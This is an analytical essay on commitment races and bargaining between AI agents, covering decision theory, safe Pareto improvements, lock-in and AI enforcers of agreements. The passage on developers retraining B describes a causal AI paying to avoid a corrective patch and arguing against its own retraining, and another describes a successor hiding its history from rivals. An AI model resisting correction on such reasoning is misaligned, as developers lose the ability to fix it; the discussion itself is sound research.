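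Both parties lose much more when their claims overlap more. Under the same rule, two parties that each claimed 60% would end up with 20% each. The essay's author also came to doubt the argument, because a party might do better to make an exception and yield to anyone who had made an unconditional demand without knowing about the exception. Yielding wouldn't have encouraged that demand, since whoever made it didn't know the party would yield. But if enough parties make the exception, blind and stubborn demands become advantageous again.

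### Why conditional commitments don't end the race

A could try to avoid a fight by making its commitment conditional. It might demand 80 units but accept 20 if it finds that B has made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that conditions like this don't remove the incentive to ignore the other side's demand. If B expects A to give way to an earlier commitment, B has a reason to make one. B also has a reason to make it without looking at A's demand, because looking might oblige B to give way instead. A can reason the same way.

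The parties are then back in a game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each party will hold firm if it thinks the other is likely enough to give way, and nothing guarantees that their expectations match.

Conditional commitments work in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each player lacks only the assurance that the other will cooperate. Each can promise to cooperate only if the other has made the same promise. A and B have a different problem, since each wants an 80–20 split in its own favour.

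DiGiovanni also considers the popular suggestion to demand a fair share and reject unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. This would prevent clashes if nearly every powerful agent did it, or if the others adapted to those who did. But a party adopts this policy without regard to what others demand, so it can't be confident that others will adapt to it. Agents that follow the same decision theory could still have different beliefs and ways of modelling the situation, and so make incompatible demands.

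Even so, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and that harsh demands won't be the norm, because more agents will accept fair ones, which makes them less risky.

### Making commitments wait

The proposed Boomerang protocol would make commitments binding only after a delay. It needs a shared system for recording commitments, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body.

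1. A party publishes a commitment, and the system records the time. The commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, such as a minute.
2. Before the period ends, the party submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it. Anyone else who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment. Otherwise, parties would race to prove that they were never going to withdraw.
3. After the period ends, the party opens the sealed decision.
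4. A party can make its decision depend on another party's only if the other party's commitment becomes binding first.

Suppose A publishes a demand for 80 units, and one second later B also demands 80 without having seen A's demand. Ordinarily they would fight. Under the protocol, each has most of a minute to notice the clash. Because B is second, it can submit a decision to withdraw if A keeps its demand. A can't submit a conditional decision like this and has good reason to keep its demand, so A gets 80 units and B gets 20.

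An extra rule lets the later party offer a deal that both would prefer, and lets the earlier party withdraw its commitment if the offer stands. In one example, a driver who would otherwise have to swerve proposes that both stop, publicly admits that the other is tougher, and pays a small sum. Both drivers end up better off, but the one who committed first still gets the better outcome.

The protocol might therefore prevent a war over the units by giving most of them to whoever committed first, even if only by a second. It gives A's early claim the recognition it lacked when D arrived. B could still keep its demand, hoping that A would back down. Getting everyone to use the protocol is the harder problem, because a party that can already make ruthless commitments elsewhere gains little by joining.

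*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which speed matters less. All the agents announce what they propose to do, see one another's proposals, and then decide whether to commit. The proposals bind only if everyone accepts, and otherwise each agent acts as it likes. B could decline a proposal that gave it 20 units. But the scheme can't help B much if A has bound itself before the talks begin.

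Even voluntary agreements can favour whoever speaks first. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), the AI agent that opened negotiations got about 60% of the points at stake under one type of contract, even when its position in the game gave it no advantage. Under contracts to trade individual tiles, the shares were close to equal.

### Making the clash less destructive

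In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, set out an agenda for a different approach, safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair. They make a clash less harmful but keep bargaining as if it would do as much harm as before.

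In simulated conflict, A and B bargain as they would have anyway. If their demands are incompatible, they simulate the war they would have fought and honour its result. Suppose both demand 80 units, each would win half the time, and the winner gets its demand. Each then averages 50 units from a clash instead of 10.

Surrogate goals, which Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build into language models, redirect threats. B first builds a successor that dislikes some harmless event, such as A broadcasting a particular signal, slightly more than it dislikes the damage A could do. The successor must give in to threats of the signal as readily as it would to threats of war. A now has a reason to threaten the signal instead, because broadcasting it would harm A less than fighting. If bargaining fails, A broadcasts the signal and B's owner loses nothing of value. But if the successor concedes, A takes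 as much as it would have by threatening war.

In both cases, the danger is that a less damaging clash encourages greedier demands. If A knew that a clash would bring it 50 units on average, committing to 80 would be worth $80p + 50(1-p)$, which is 30 units more than waiting at any value of $p$. The one-quarter threshold would therefore disappear, and everyone would commit.

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore looks for ways to keep demands the same as they would have been without the scheme. One condition is that a party must demand the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part. A stricter condition is that it must demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse to take part. A party that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% had it expected a refusal, meets the first condition but not the second. Whether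 parties need to meet the stricter condition is still unresolved.

The agenda mentions other obstacles. The parties might insist on different improvements and so face a new bargaining problem. They might also have locked themselves into crude commitments before anyone thought of a safer scheme. Surrogate goals arguably have to come before any other bargaining commitments, because an agent with nothing real to lose could set its demands too high. The race to commit first makes it harder to adopt them in time.

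### Who gets the units when nobody fights

These schemes would do little to make the division more equal. In the balanced race between A and B, there was a 56% chance of a fight and a 38% chance of an 80–20 split. If A and B made the same demands but replaced every fight with a simulated one, the fights would become 80–20 splits as well. Each party's average would rise from 27.5 units to 50, but about 94% of races would end with one party holding four fifths of the resource.

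Some safe Pareto improvements do narrow the gap. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. When the first player dares and the second swerves, they get 5 and 1, and when both dare, they get −9 each. The second player can also concede, an option it would never normally choose, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and act on the result. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they lose only 2 each. Every payoff $v$ becomes $0.5v + 2.5$, which leaves the incentives unchanged, so both players have reason to write whatever they would otherwise have done.

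*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives a similar example in which two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway. The winner still gets 5, but the loser gets 2 instead of 0. Others can check afterwards whether the countries kept their agreement, so courts or reputation could help enforce it.

But these improvements require something extra to share. When A gets 80 units and B gets 20, nothing is left over, so neither can gain unless the other loses. The same is true of an equal split. A formula like the one for Chicken would have to leave payoffs of 80 and 50 unchanged, and the only such formula leaves every payoff the same. Side payments between A and B don't help, because they only move the same 100 units around.

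An outsider could help by buying a contract tied to the outcome of the players' paper game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this works in nearly every game where the total payoff can vary. Suppose A and B agree that if their demands clash, they will keep 10 units each, without fighting, and give the other 80 to the buyer. A buyer who thinks a clash is 50% likely might pay up to 40 units for this, or 20 to each party. Both are then 20 units better off whatever happens, and their reasons for committing or waiting don't change. If A wins the race, it has 100 units and B has 40, so A is still 60 units ahead.

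## Whether targets could become resistant in time

All of A's gains so far depend on meeting a B that gives in. If A learned, before binding itself, that B refuses harsh demands, A would usually do better to ask for less. The argument's third premise is that targets don't acquire a disposition to refuse until it is too late to matter. They may well want one sooner, but the most obvious one, refusing everything below a fair share, is dangerous to have.

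### Accepting just often enough

In a \$10 Ultimatum Game, a responder who insists on \$5 gets nothing from a proposer who believes \$4.99 is fair. But a responder who will take anything close to \$5 gives proposers a reason to offer less. Yudkowsky suggests accepting unfair offers only some of the time.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article from a reference site on mathematics and AI alignment, works through the case of a responder who thinks \$5 is fair. If the proposer tries to keep $k$ dollars, with $k$ above 5, the responder accepts with a probability $p$ low enough that

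$$pk < 5$$

The proposer can get \$5 for certain by offering an equal split, so the responder can make greed unprofitable by accepting greedier offers rarely enough that the proposer expects less than \$5 from them. If the proposer tries to keep \$9, the responder must accept less than 5/9 of the time, or about 55%. If it tries to keep \$6, the responder can accept almost 5/6 of the time.

Arbital suggests the formula $p = (5/k)^{1.01}$. The exponent makes greedier proposers do slightly worse. A proposer who keeps \$6 averages about \$4.99, and the responder averages \$3.33. A proposer who keeps \$9 averages \$4.97, and the responder averages only 55 cents.

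Other formulas would also deter greed, but they waste more money. A reader of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay that extends the rule to threats in general, proposed accepting an offer of a fraction $f$ of the money with probability $f$. The proposer then gets $f(1-f)$ of the money on average, which is highest at an equal split. But this responder accepts \$4 only 40% of the time and \$1 only 10% of the time, compared with 83% and 55% under Arbital's formula.

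All this assumes that the proposer adjusts. If the proposer will keep \$9 whatever happens, the responder averages 55 cents instead of the \$1 it would get by always accepting. The proposer loses about \$4 on average, and nearly \$4.50 of the \$10 goes to nobody.

The same rule works for A and B, adjusted for the 10 units that each would still get from a fight. To make a demand for 89 unprofitable, B has to accept it less than about 51% of the time. If A makes the demand anyway, B averages 10.5 units instead of the 11 it would get by always accepting, so it loses only half a unit by resisting. B loses more by resisting a milder demand. It can accept a demand for 70 at most two thirds of the time, and would then average 23.3 units instead of 30.

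Resistance also brings larger expected losses when a fight would be a catastrophe. Suppose that in a game of Chicken, each driver loses 100 points in a crash. A driver who holds firm while the other swerves gains 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. If a fair result would be worth 2 points to each, a resistant driver can swerve about 97% of the time and still leave the other no better off holding firm than accepting the fair result. But if the other driver has already thrown away the steering wheel, refusing to swerve the remaining 3% of the time adds about 2.8 points to the resistant driver's average loss, nearly three times the loss from swerving.

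### What the rule takes for granted

To choose the right probability, B has to know what A stands to gain and lose. Suppose B thinks a fight would leave A with 10 units, and therefore accepts 89–11 splits half the time. If A has better defences than B realised and would keep 30 units after a fight, A would average about 60 by demanding 89. That makes the demand profitable, and B would have to cut its acceptance rate to about a third to deter it.

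The offer also has to be final. Suppose a responder uses the rule once and after that accepts only an equal split. A proposer can first try to keep \$9, which works 5/9 of the time, and otherwise fall back on \$5, for an average of about \$7.20. The responder could reject every opening offer from such a proposer, explain the rule, and apply it only to the second offer. But some second offers are better for innocent reasons, such as the proposer's other options turning out worse than it expected, and the responder can't always tell. This is a smaller worry with A, since A rebuilt its controls so that it couldn't make a second offer.

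A subtler difficulty is recognising a threat. Nobody should hold their ground against a boulder that happens to be rolling towards them, because boulders don't respond to incentives. A committer might therefore try to appear just as unresponsive, or send a representative who has no authority to negotiate. Defenders of the rule reply that what matters is whether someone created the danger to get a concession. That is sensible, but B then has to work out how the danger arose.

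Some rivals may not respond to the odds as intended. One objection in the discussion of *Probabilistic Negotiation* is that refusing low offers only some of the time gives overoptimistic opponents an excuse to make them and hope to get lucky. They would have no such hope if every offer below a fixed threshold were refused.

A could also use the same logic against B by adopting a policy that doesn't change when B refuses. The comments on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* include this objection and the suggestion that targets might have an advantage because they can cooperate with one another. The commenter thought there could equally be factors that favour the threatener. Arbital concedes that nobody has derived the rule, or its notion of fairness, from first principles.

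These gaps keep the rule from being a general solution, but A would still have good reason to ask for less if it saw B following the rule. The larger question is whether a causal agent would adopt it.

### What a causal agent would turn itself into

Once B has seen a binding demand for 89 units, it does better by accepting than by leaving the matter to chance. So a causal B would follow the rule only if it had modified itself to do so before seeing the demand.

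Causal agents sometimes have reason to modify themselves. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that is about to be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent can see that turning itself into a cooperator will produce two cooperators, so it makes the change. If it waits until afterwards, each copy treats the other's choice as fixed and neither changes, even though both will make the same choice.

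A causal agent therefore wants its future self to take account of how others copy or predict it, but only if they do so after the agent modifies itself. Logical decision theorists use the name Son-of-CDT for the decision procedure that a causal agent would build into its successor or its modified self. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, the successor always does whatever would have been best according to the agent's causal reasoning at the time of the change.

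Arbital illustrates this with an agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and expects to face Newcomb's problem later. It wants its successor to take only one box if the predictor scans it at 8am, but both boxes if the scan was at 6am. The predictor is right about the successor either way, since it can foresee the rewriting. But the agent doesn't think anything it does at 7am can affect a prediction based on a 6am scan.

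A causal agent may not pick the successor that would end up richest, which would often be one that follows logical decision theory. This is because it estimates how rich each successor would be by holding fixed whatever the choice of successor doesn't cause. If the scan was at 6am, the million is already either in the box or not, so a successor that takes both boxes always looks \$1,000 richer. The problem would persist over time because, according to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any agents that the successor builds will have the same cut-off.

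### When the rival looked

Whether B's resistance can deter A therefore depends on when A commits and what A has looked at. The table shows how many units B ends up with if it can rewrite itself on Monday to refuse anything below 50 units.

| What A does | B stays as it is | B rewrites itself, by its own causal estimate | What an agent that would rewrite itself really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects B on Tuesday, then decides what to demand | 11 | 50 | 50 |
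| Bound itself to demand 89 on Sunday, whatever B might do | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Copied B's original code on Sunday, and uses it on Tuesday to predict B and decide what to demand | 11 | 10 | 50 |

When A inspects B on Tuesday, the rewriting causes A to lower its demand, and a causal agent can see that. B stands to gain 39 units and risks only 1, so it can justify the change if there is more than a 2.5% chance that A is still free to adjust.

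B needs more confidence to resist a milder demand. If B expects A to ask for 70, flat refusal risks 20 units to gain 20, so B would want the chance to be above 50%. With the probabilistic rule, B would risk only 6.7 units, and a 25% chance would be enough. A committer that worries about resistance therefore has another reason not to ask for too much.

Becoming resistant deters A only if A looks, though. DiGiovanni argues that selection favours agents whose conduct leads observers to treat them better, not agents that act as if they were being watched when they weren't. If B rewrites itself in secret, it won't deter A and may only cause a fight.

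If A bound itself on Sunday, it is too late for B to deter A by rewriting itself, whichever decision theory B follows, though rewriting could still affect B's reputation with others. An agent that follows logical decision theory might still refuse A's demand if it thought A had been able to predict its response, but here A committed without trying to predict B.

Causal and logical agents behave differently when someone else has a copy of their original code. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a problem they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher known for honesty has the original code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that will cost each of them \$150 million unless the system pays \$100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

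A system that would use this chance to make itself refuse to pay is safe, because the researcher can predict that from the original code. But a causal agent treats the researcher's prediction as a separate calculation that it can't influence. If the calculation shows that it will refuse, no virus is coming and it doesn't need to change. If the calculation shows that it will pay, the virus is coming, and paying \$100 million is better than losing \$150 million. So it doesn't change itself, and the researcher, foreseeing this, sends the virus. The same reasoning stops it from making the change even before the researcher has the code.

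A causal agent might escape if it suspects that the researcher predicts it by running it. When A runs B's original code in a detailed simulation, B can't rule out being the simulated copy, whose choices do affect what A demands. If B cares about the real B's units, the rewriting gains 39 of them if it is the copy and loses 1 if it isn't, so any chance above 2.5% of being the copy would justify it. But A may not need such a detailed simulation, because it could see that the code follows causal decision theory and work out what B will do.

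Son-of-CDT yields to commitments made before the cut-off and resists later ones, so rivals have a reason to make their commitments look older than they are. If B can't check the dates, it has to choose between fighting some rivals it can't deter and giving in to some it could have deterred.

### Yudkowsky and Cohen

In 2018, Yudkowsky and Michael Cohen debated online whether the builders of a superintelligent causal agent should worry about early commitments against it. Cohen thought that if the agent had the right goals, the chance of a good outcome was above 99%. The agent might not stay causal for long, but Cohen was willing to trust whatever it chose to become.

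Yudkowsky disagreed, and the argument has four steps:

1. A logical agent can settle on rejecting any offer below \$9.99 when there are \$10 to divide, and a causal agent that foresees this will offer \$9.99.
2. A causal agent regards the logical agent's stance as something that its own choices don't control.
3. It regards the stance in the same way when it designs a successor, and so builds one that will also settle for a cent.
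4. The successor's successors inherit the weakness.

Cohen asked whether an agent could fix the problem in time if it could rewrite itself freely before any rival existed. Yudkowsky said no, because the agent would predict that a later logical agent would ignore the fix. He concluded that causal agents, and the agents they build, "lose all the precommitment wars".

The first step is reasonable if the causal agent is sure of what it foresees, but the third requires it to be almost certain. A successor that refuses less than \$5 loses a cent against rivals that still demand \$9.99 and gains nearly \$5 against rivals that back down. The causal agent would therefore build that successor unless it was more than 99.8% confident that its rivals would ignore the change. If it expected a demand for \$7 instead, it would give in if it was more than 40% confident of this. So Yudkowsky's argument is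 more convincing about large losses than about nearly total ones.

Cohen then objected that it is unclear which agents count as a causal agent's descendants. If logical agents exploit everyone born after the first causal decision theorist, they must exploit everybody, since some humans have been causal decision theorists. Cohen asked whether a logical AI system whose human creator had a causal ancestor would also get one cent.

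This objection seems strong where the rival treats systems differently depending on who designed them. But a rival that only predicts whether a system will yield doesn't need to know who designed it. If it predicts this by reading the system's current code, it is in the same position as A on Tuesday, and the system benefits from resisting. Ancestry matters only if the rival has resolved to ignore refusals from systems that causal agents designed. This resolve benefits the rival only if the designers foresaw it. If they didn't, and built a system that refuses, both sides get nothing.

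Yudkowsky answered Cohen that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as causal decision theory itself and as easy to exploit. Cohen replied that the successor could be almost anything, depending on which rivals the causal agent expects. On Cohen's view, if logical agents would treat even one kind of successor fairly, the causal agent will build that kind. Both are partly right, because the algorithm is definite but what it does depends on the rivals. It resists exploitation by any rival that it expects to inspect it and adjust in response. Cohen's reply doesn't help with rivals whose stance the causal agent considers already settled.

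Linda Linsefors added that the rival would have to know the successor's history. The successor could hide it, pretend it had always been a logical agent, or leave the rival unsure. This might work against a rival with no prior knowledge of the successor. It would be harder if the rival already had the original code, or treated systems that conceal their origins as causal until they prove otherwise. A successor that wants others to believe its refusals also has reason to let them inspect it, and inspection could reveal its origins.

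Cohen's last objection was that the first superintelligent system would gain a decisive advantage and prevent any challenger from appearing. Cohen admitted that relying on this would concede much of the argument. The objection may answer the worry about a single causal superintelligence, but in a multipolar world no system has such an advantage. A smaller lead could still help, because a causal system that rebuilt itself two years before its rivals existed would face many rivals that had never seen the original and could still adjust.

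Yudkowsky thought that a first system with a limited task could probably get by on causal decision theory if it reasoned only about immediate matters and couldn't freely rewrite itself. Such a system wouldn't be bargaining over most of the world's resources on anyone's behalf.

### Defences that agents already have

So far B has been a pure causal agent that must become resistant through reasoning. In later comments on the 2019 essay, Kokotajlo doubted that many real agents would start out like that. People and AI systems pick up habits from evolution, training or culture before they think about commitment races, and some of those habits protect them from exploitation. Kokotajlo also thought that an agent that understood the problem would tend to move away from pure consequentialism. As more agents did so, bullying would become less profitable because more demands would end in fights.

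People's behaviour in the Ultimatum Game is consistent with this, since they reject very low offers without needing any theory. AI systems that learn from human writing may pick up a similar tendency, but the evidence for that is thin, and the models in Ali's bargaining games didn't hold out for a better share.

Kokotajlo suggested one way to build such a defence on purpose. The agent maximises expected utility, but uses a classifier to score whether an action would let it be exploited, and avoids actions that score too high. A cleverer rival might search for a demand that the classifier misses, perhaps by testing thousands of variants on a copy of the agent. The classifier could treat signs of such a search as exploitation too, but the agent would have to know that someone has a copy. The agent could also put off thinking about what hostile rivals might commit to until it has a sound bargaining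 policy, so that it learns less that could be used to pressure it.

DiGiovanni replied that a defence like this protects its owner only if would-be exploiters respond to it. He noted that exploiters may have committed to never compromising, for the same reasons, and may carry out their threats even when doing so no longer benefits them. Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in may still get hurt, but can't be exploited, because the exploiter gets no benefit. The two largely agreed after that. If B refuses, A doesn't get its 89 units, but if A was already committed, the two go to war and B ends up with 10 units.

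Wei Dai, who proposed an early form of logical decision theory in 2009, was less hopeful than either Kokotajlo or Yudkowsky. Dai wasn't sure that the problem has a good solution even in theory, and thought it possible that everyone would just try to win the race by being as clever as they could. Dai also didn't expect much from human example, because people give in to threats that nobody can carry out, governments negotiate with terrorists, and many philosophers favour causal decision theory. AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better at resisting threats, and perhaps worse, since they may face threats unlike any in human history.

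Kokotajlo accepted that systems that defer to humans would bargain about as well as humans do, but pointed out that human societies mostly function anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. That comparison is less reassuring for powers that answer to no government, since they would have to create a substitute. Kokotajlo thought they probably would, but still ranked commitment races among the most important problems to work on. One fear was that developers would build naive consequentialists, knowingly or by accident.

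### Resistance that developers install

B's developers could also retrain it, or replace it with a system that refuses unfair demands, even if B sees no reason for the change. This could help most where A has copied B's original code, because a causal B wouldn't make the change itself in that case.

Retraining B would work only if A took the developers into account. If A studied B's code on Sunday and assumed that nobody would change it, A will bind itself to 89 and B will refuse. The developers would want to retrain B early, announce it, and let A inspect the result. If A does so before committing, it can see that the code it copied is out of date.

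B may object to the retraining even if it shares its developers' goals completely. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent that expects Retro Blackmail might pay to avoid a patch that would make it refuse the blackmailer's demand. It believes the virus is coming regardless, so the patch would make it lose \$150 million instead of \$100 million. If it is certain that the researcher's prediction won't change, it would pay up to \$49 million to avoid the patch.

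On the same reasoning, B would give up at most 1 unit to avoid a patch that made it reject a demand for 89, but up to 20 units if it expected a demand for 70. So if developers ask a causal system whether it needs retraining, it could honestly say no and give good arguments. They should give that advice some weight if the rival has already committed. But if the rival is still deciding based on what it expects them to do, the system's reasoning leaves out the main benefit of the patch.

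DiGiovanni worries that people might lock bad commitments into early AI systems, for example by training them to demand a fair share and reject anything less, with no other safeguards. Two such systems might clash over what is fair. DiGiovanni would at least instruct AI systems to be cautious about difficult decision-theoretic problems that they might otherwise settle without consulting anyone. The people they consult would also need to understand these problems. But B may not have time to consult anyone if a rival can bind itself in seconds.

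The developers' best chance is therefore before deployment, when no rival has been able to study the system. They may have to start some of the work well before then, since DiGiovanni suspects that making cooperative commitments credible will take time.

### What late resistance can recover

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a late escape of this kind in 1984. You and I live on a desert island, and you have a bomb that could destroy it. You have made yourself into someone who always carries out threats, and I can see this, so I work for you as a slave. Then I make myself into someone who always ignores threats, and let you see it. You no longer gain by threatening me, so I am free. In Parfit's story, you were foolish not to have threatened beforehand to ignore any such change in me.

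The change stops the slavery because the owner needed a new threat for each piece of work, but it doesn't bring back the labour already done. It also leaves some danger. The owner later forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb over a coconut, and both die when the former slave refuses.

B would be in a similar position if A had to make a fresh demand for every new resource. Suppose ten resources of 100 units each arrive one after another, and B becomes resistant after giving up 89 units of the first. If they split the other nine equally, A ends up with 539 of the 1,000 units, or 54%. If the first resource instead holds 900 units, and B gives up the same share of it before they split the remaining 100 units equally, A ends up with about 85%. A short period of weakness matters much more if most of the resources are divided before B becomes resistant.

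Payments that B still owes are harder to classify. Suppose B agreed to hand over the 89 units in ten yearly instalments and becomes resistant after five of them. If A bound itself only to get the agreement signed, it would need a new threat to collect the remaining 44.5 units, and B could now deter that threat. If A bound itself to fight over any missed instalment, and a fight would still leave B with 10 units, B faces an old commitment again and would do worse by refusing, since paying leaves it with 11.

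A careful committer would anticipate this and demand everything at once, or demand that B also promise never to modify itself. Wei Dai pointed to a more extreme possibility. People who exploit others today have to keep them alive, and not so miserable that they rebel. A rival with advanced AI could instead demand that its target build a system loyal to the rival and let that system take over, after which it wouldn't matter what the target learned about resisting threats.

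## What would make a division last

After the bargain, B still exists and still wants more than 11 units. Unless A has made B give up control entirely, A has to protect its gains from B, which would like to take them back. Part of the argument's fourth premise is that A can do this.

### What it means for a share to be locked in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. This definition is more precise than the term alone, which can suggest that nobody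 could undo the division even if everyone wanted to.

Suppose this observer initially thinks A's eventual share could be almost anything. If the bargain makes the observer nearly certain that A will end up with 80 to 95%, it has locked in A's share, even if A and B trade individual units every day. The same is true if the bargain makes the observer nearly certain that A will eventually own everything. But if the 89–11 split lasts a century and then collapses into something the observer couldn't have foreseen, it was never locked in.

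The philosopher William MacAskill knows of no better definition of lock-in, but he prefers the term in the title of Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). One reason is that "lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot leave, while some of the most important cases involve people who could change things but never do. Another is that lock-in is hard to define as a state that lasts. Almost any society lasts if it is described loosely enough, but a strict description would miss one that swings between boom and bust forever. There is also no sharp line between "notable" uncertainty and a smaller amount, so MacAskill treats lock-in as just a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

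MacAskill calls an effect persistently path-dependent if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. A division that depends on who committed a second earlier could easily have gone the other way. Whether it would change how good the future is is less clear. If the owners of A and B would use the units in much the same way, a permanent 89–11 split would matter a great deal to them but much less to everyone else.

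Some definitions of lock-in wouldn't cover two powers with separate shares, however long they kept them. One by Riedel, which appears in *What is lock-in?*, requires a single AI system that makes the highest-level decisions and has values that never change.

The split could last because B can't change it or because B doesn't want to. A could also end it by giving B 39 units, so it will last only if A's owners never become more generous. MacAskill points out that people who live indefinitely, or can fix their own preferences, could keep the same values for as long as they hold power. B's wishes might change too. Most future beings will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and MacAskill notes that a regime doesn't need to watch citizens it knows will never rebel. A could therefore demand that B build successors that approve of the split, and if B did so, A would no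 longer need to threaten anyone.

### Resources, payments and claims

How much enforcement A needs depends on what it has won. A may already hold the 89 units, it may have B's promise to transfer them over time, or the two may have agreed on how to divide something that nobody holds yet.

If A already holds the units, B has to act to change the split. Suppose B could try to seize 20 units, with a 10% chance of success, but the attempt would use up 5 of its own. B would gain 2 units on average, which is less than the 5 it uses, so it wouldn't try. B has good reason to expect resistance, because resisting lets A keep the 20 units. But A has to maintain its defences, because the attempt would be worthwhile if B's chance of success rose above 25%.

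If the division relies on B making payments to A, B benefits when nobody acts. Suppose B owes 8.9 units a year for ten years, and A would have to spend 15 units to punish a missed payment. In the final year, A would spend more on punishment than the payment is worth, so B can safely keep the 8.9 units. A's threat then fails in the earlier years too, just as a reputation for refusing does when everyone knows which bargain is the last. A could avoid this by binding itself to punish every missed payment, but that commitment would have to hold for all ten years. Payments with no end date are easier to enforce in one respect, since A would recover its 15 units within two years if a single punishment made B resume paying.

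An independent party could hold B's payments in escrow only if B already had the units. As Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out, escrow can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet. Most common-law courts also generally won't let people sign away future income from a contract not yet made.

Claims on resources that nobody holds yet may be the most valuable winnings and the hardest to enforce. Suppose A and B divide a hundred empty star systems 89 to 11 before either can reach them. If B then reaches 30 of them first, it holds 19 more than its share, and A has to dislodge it from those, which is harder if territory is easy to defend. Parties that never agreed to the split could also settle some of the systems.

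Much would also depend on how society hands out new resources. Forethought notes that in a fair auction, someone with twice as much money could buy twice as many stars. If A and B were the only bidders, A could use the 89 units it already had to buy about 89% of the new resource, without any promise from B. If a government instead gave every citizen an equal share, A would need B's owners to hand over their shares afterwards. If nobody could sell their share, A could get at most political support from them.

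People may later be able to own resources that nobody can own today. In the early 20th century, nobody could legally own part of the radio spectrum. People laughed at the first serious proposal to auction it, but the first US auction raised more than \$600 million. A committer that can choose should therefore prefer resources it can hold immediately, even if it gets fewer of them. It could later use ordinary wealth to buy a large share of a new resource, without needing anyone to enforce the original bargain.

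### An enforcer that never dies

A could leave enforcement to an AI system. MacAskill describes how a dominant power might use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The same steps could enforce a division of resources:

1. Train the AGI to understand the terms and make enforcing them its goal.
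2. Put it in charge, or make every military and police system obey the terms and consult it in unclear cases. These systems also stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. Store copies of it in many places, so that no local accident can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original whenever necessary, to check that the working systems haven't drifted from their goals as they learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

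Even a simple split would sometimes need interpreting. If an invention made B's 11 units as valuable as A's 89, the enforcer would have to decide whether the split applied to the number of units or to their value. Finnveden and colleagues suggest bringing back several copies of the original system, describing the situation to each in a different way, and letting them compare conclusions. A majority vote can correct random errors. If each of nine copies had an independent 5% chance of ruling wrongly, the majority would be wrong about 3 times in 100,000. But voting wouldn't help much if all nine shared a misunderstanding. A cautious institution could also keep its systems away from arguments that might change their goals, although it would then learn less.

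Finnveden and colleagues are confident that digital error correction can preserve goals exactly. They are somewhat less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to those goals while learning about the world. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to.

Their claims about keeping power are narrower. These concern what they call a dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic superiority.

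| Claim | Does it depend on dominance? |
|---|---|
| Exact copies of the goals can survive for millions of years | No |
| AI systems can stay faithful to those goals | No, but it is easier for an institution that doesn't have to keep up with rivals |
| The institution can survive natural disasters | No, if it has copies and supplies in enough places |
| It can stop others from building a force that could defeat it | Yes |
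| It can stop others from leaving to build a rival power in space | Yes |
| It can keep its power for millions of years | Yes |

In a multipolar world, B could preserve its determination to take back the 89 units just as well as A could preserve its determination to keep them. A would also find it harder to keep its enforcer stable. A dominant institution could test its AI systems with slow, expensive methods, or even halt technological progress, because it could stop anyone else from building better ones. If A did this while B kept improving its own systems, A's enforcer would fall behind.

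The powerful parties could instead create a dominant institution together. Finnveden and colleagues describe a large majority of the world's economic and military powers setting up such an institution and giving it the means to defend itself. They suggest this could solve commitment problems, which are one reason rational parties may go to war. MacAskill thinks two countries could also build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify that all the other's military and police systems would obey it. This would require much better ways of reading an AI system's goals from its internal workings, and B would have to let A inspect its systems.

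### Territory that is easier to hold than to take

A division could also last without an enforcer if conquest used up more resources than it gained. This could happen under defence-dominance, where territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. If an attacker uses up three units to seize one, A would need 33 units to take B's 11, and B would run out after taking fewer than four of A's. Neither would gain by attacking, so the split could last even if they didn't trust each other at all.

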